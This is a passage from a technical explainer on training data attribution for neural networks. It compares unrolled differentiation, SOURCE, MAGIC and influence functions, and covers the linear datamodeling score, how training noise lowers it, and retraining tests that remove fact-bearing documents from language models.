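Unrolled differentiation doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Skipping z at one step shifts the weights, and each later step multiplies that shift by about I − ηH. To estimate z's total effect on the final weights, the method takes the shift from each step that used z and adds up what remains of them at the end of training.

With constant curvature σ and a constant gradient, the shift in the weights after K steps at learning rate η is proportional to (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ, while an influence function uses 1/σ. The table compares the two factors for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

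| Curvature σ | Unrolled | Influence function | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |

Where the loss surface is nearly flat, 100 steps are not enough to reach the new minimum, so the undamped influence function overestimates the effect tenfold. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, removes most of the overestimate. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives this value, which others had to find by trial and error.

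Exact unrolling needs the weights from every step of training. The largest network it was known to have worked on had 300,000 parameters, according to "Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation". The paper's own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a few saved checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments) and takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. SOURCE can also handle a model trained on one dataset and then another, because it can treat each stage as a segment. Influence functions have to pool the two datasets as if the final weights were the best ones for both.

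Ilyas and Engstrom return to exact calculation with MAGIC, which predicts the effect of a deletion within one fixed run. It works backward through the training steps to compute the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. To save memory, it stores only some intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed.

To test MAGIC, researchers removed random groups of training examples, retrained with the same seed, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods reached at most 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, while the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order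 of magnitude. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, because it relies on a derivative, which is accurate only for small changes.

Part of the gap between the methods arises because the test covers one fixed run, while the earlier methods are designed to estimate the average over runs.

The first of MAGIC's two practical limits is computation, since each query takes three to five times as long as training the model. Scoring 1,000 queries takes as long as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, about the number Feldman and Zhang used to score every pair of training and test images in CIFAR-100. A single query needs much less computation, about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10.

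The second limit is that training has to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight changes the output proportionally more. Standard training often isn't smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to modify the training recipe. A simple alternative was to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive to small changes at the start of training. But the method then can't measure what examples contributed during those first steps.

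### The linear datamodeling score

The correlations that Ilyas and Engstrom report, like the ImageNet correlations of 0.21 and 0.19, are values of the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It has become the standard way to test attribution methods against retraining. To compute it:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, often half the data.
2. Train R models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs on the query.
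3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs over the M subsets.
5. Average the result over many queries.

Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = −3, where a higher score means a larger margin on the query.

| Subset | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
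|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Average margin after retraining | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The two rankings match except for two swapped pairs of neighbors, so the LDS is 0.89. Multiplying all four scores by 100 would not change the LDS, so a high LDS does not mean the predicted effects have the right size.

The LDS tests the scores of single examples indirectly. If effects add up and there is no training noise, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets of equal size is the same as the correlation between estimated and true effects across training examples. Testing the scores with large subsets takes far fewer training runs than deleting examples one at a time.

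### How training noise lowers the score

Averaging over R seeds leaves some noise in the measured outputs, and this lowers the LDS of every method. Noise that is independent of the predictions does not change their covariance with the outputs, but it multiplies the variance of the outputs by 1 + λ/R, where λ is again the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Hence

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

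The table gives the highest correlation that a perfect method could reach, using the median values of λ from Vary and colleagues.

| Task | λ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine-layer network | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Published tests often use five seeds. With that many on CIFAR-10, a method with a measured correlation of 0.40 would have a true correlation of 0.52. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same number of seeds or both corrected for noise.

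The same formula explains why single deletions are a poor test. Bae and colleagues found that the LDS of every method they tested, including SOURCE, dropped sharply when each subset left out only one example. By the rough estimate in the section on the number of runs, noise has about 43,000 times the variance of a typical single effect on CIFAR-10, so even with 100 seeds per deletion, a perfect method would score only about 0.05. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a perfect method would score about 0.42, close to what Li and colleagues measured for their single deletions.

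Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it away. They train at least two models on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between them, and subtract its share from the variance of the outputs. For example, suppose an experimenter trains two models per subset and finds a variance of 3.43 between seeds and a variance of 2.715 across subsets for the two-seed averages. Noise accounts for 3.43/2 = 1.715 of the variance across subsets, which leaves 1 for the effect of the data. A measured correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √(2.715/1) = 0.49.

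With this correction, two seeds per subset gave a less biased result on CIFAR-10 than 20 seeds without it. Vary and colleagues could also reproduce the usual five-seed LDS, including its noise, with two to five times fewer training runs. For a test with 100 subsets, that means 100 to 250 runs instead of 500. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, and they convert the result to a rank correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. Across 220 combinations of task, method and settings, the average error from this assumption was below 0.006.

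Using few subsets also lowers the LDS. If the true rank correlation is 0.48 and the data are normal, the LDS averages 0.44 with ten subsets and 0.48 with 100. Averaging over thousands of queries does not remove this bias, because the bias lowers every query's score. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula from 1948. On CIFAR-10, the corrected LDS from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected LDS from 96. This result is for the average over 2,000 queries, and the score for any one query would still be very uncertain.

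A high LDS also does not guarantee that a method finds the most important examples. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS when the researchers averaged scores over ten models. But when they removed each method's top-ranked images for each query and retrained, SOURCE's removals caused more misclassifications than those of any other method they tested. This removal test depends on the few examples at the top of the ranking, whereas the random subsets used in LDS mostly test the combined effect of many ordinary examples.

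### Removing the documents behind a language model's answers

For language models, many tests check only whether an attribution method can find the documents that state a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented computer functions that always return the same value, with 1 to 50 documents per function. Because the functions were invented, the model could have learned about them only from those documents. BM25, a search formula that only matches words, found every relevant document. When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the share found by TRAK fell from 88% to 7%.

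Much of the problem came from the loss. For a word that the model predicts with probability p, the gradients of the usual loss and of the negative log-odds are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the log-probability is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds, so the words that state a fact the model has learned well contribute almost nothing to the usual log-probability gradient. Switching to log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document let EK-FAC find every relevant document. Across six methods and three tasks, the share of relevant documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

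However, finding the documents that state a fact doesn't measure their influence. If 50 documents state it, each may have almost no influence on its own.

Yu and colleagues therefore also removed documents and retrained, using FTRACE-TREX, an older collection of real facts with annotations marking the training examples that state each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning. Of the training examples, 11,522 (0.7%) state one of these facts. Each attribution method selected the same number of examples for removal, cycling through the 50 facts. The table gives the average fall in accuracy after retraining, in percentage points, with standard errors.

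| Removed examples | Share of annotated examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 ± 3 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 | 2.4 |
| Grad-Dot, as published | 8% | 7 ± 3 | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds, ten tokens | 18% | 23 ± 2 | 7.7 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 ± 2 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 ± 4 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 ± 2 | 10.9 |
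| EK-FAC, log-odds, ten tokens | 28% | 46 ± 3 | 13.9 |

Removing every annotated example lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC, or by any of the methods with log-odds, lowered it much more, although these selections included fewer than a third of the annotated examples. Removing the examples chosen by the published versions of TRAK and Grad-Dot lowered accuracy no more than removing the annotated ones.

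Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the documents a model needs are not the annotated ones. Some of the removed examples probably taught the model how to answer a type of question, such as which country a place is in. The last column supports this, because accuracy also fell on other facts of the same type. But even after subtracting that fall, removing EK-FAC's best selection lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 8 for removing the annotated examples. The annotations may also have missed examples that state or imply the facts, so the model could still learn those facts after the removal.

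The standard errors cover only differences between seeds, and the annotated and BM25 removals had three seeds instead of eight. Another 50 facts could give different numbers, though the gap between 9 and 46 points is too large for the choice of facts to explain easily.

The size of the effect also depends on what the retrained models are compared with. Models retrained with nothing removed got 86% of the 50 facts right on average, because the facts had been chosen using a different seed. Some earlier work used the original model as the baseline and counted it as 100% accurate. By that standard, removing the annotated examples would seem to lower accuracy by 23 points, 14 of them unrelated to the removal. In earlier tests, each method also removed its top 500 examples for every fact. Counting shared examples once, this would have meant removing 4,800 examples for one method and 18,200 for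 another.

### What to demand of a validation

A reader deciding whether to trust an attribution method should look for the following in its tests:

- A clear statement of the reference. Retraining from scratch, training further and the PBRF can give different answers, as can one fixed run and an average over seeds.
- The highest score that a perfect method could reach. This requires at least two seeds per subset, and without it a low correlation could be due to noise.
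- A control retrained with nothing removed, using the same seeds as the other runs.
- The same number of examples removed for every method, and a comparison with random removal and simple word matching.
- Removals like those in the claim. Random halves are a poor test of whether a model depends on a few top-ranked documents.
- Predicted and measured effects in the same units, if anyone will rely on their size.
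- The effect on other queries, to separate the loss of one fact from general damage.
- Error bars that cover the choice of queries and of removed examples as well as the seeds.
- At least a few runs at full size, if the scores come from a smaller model.
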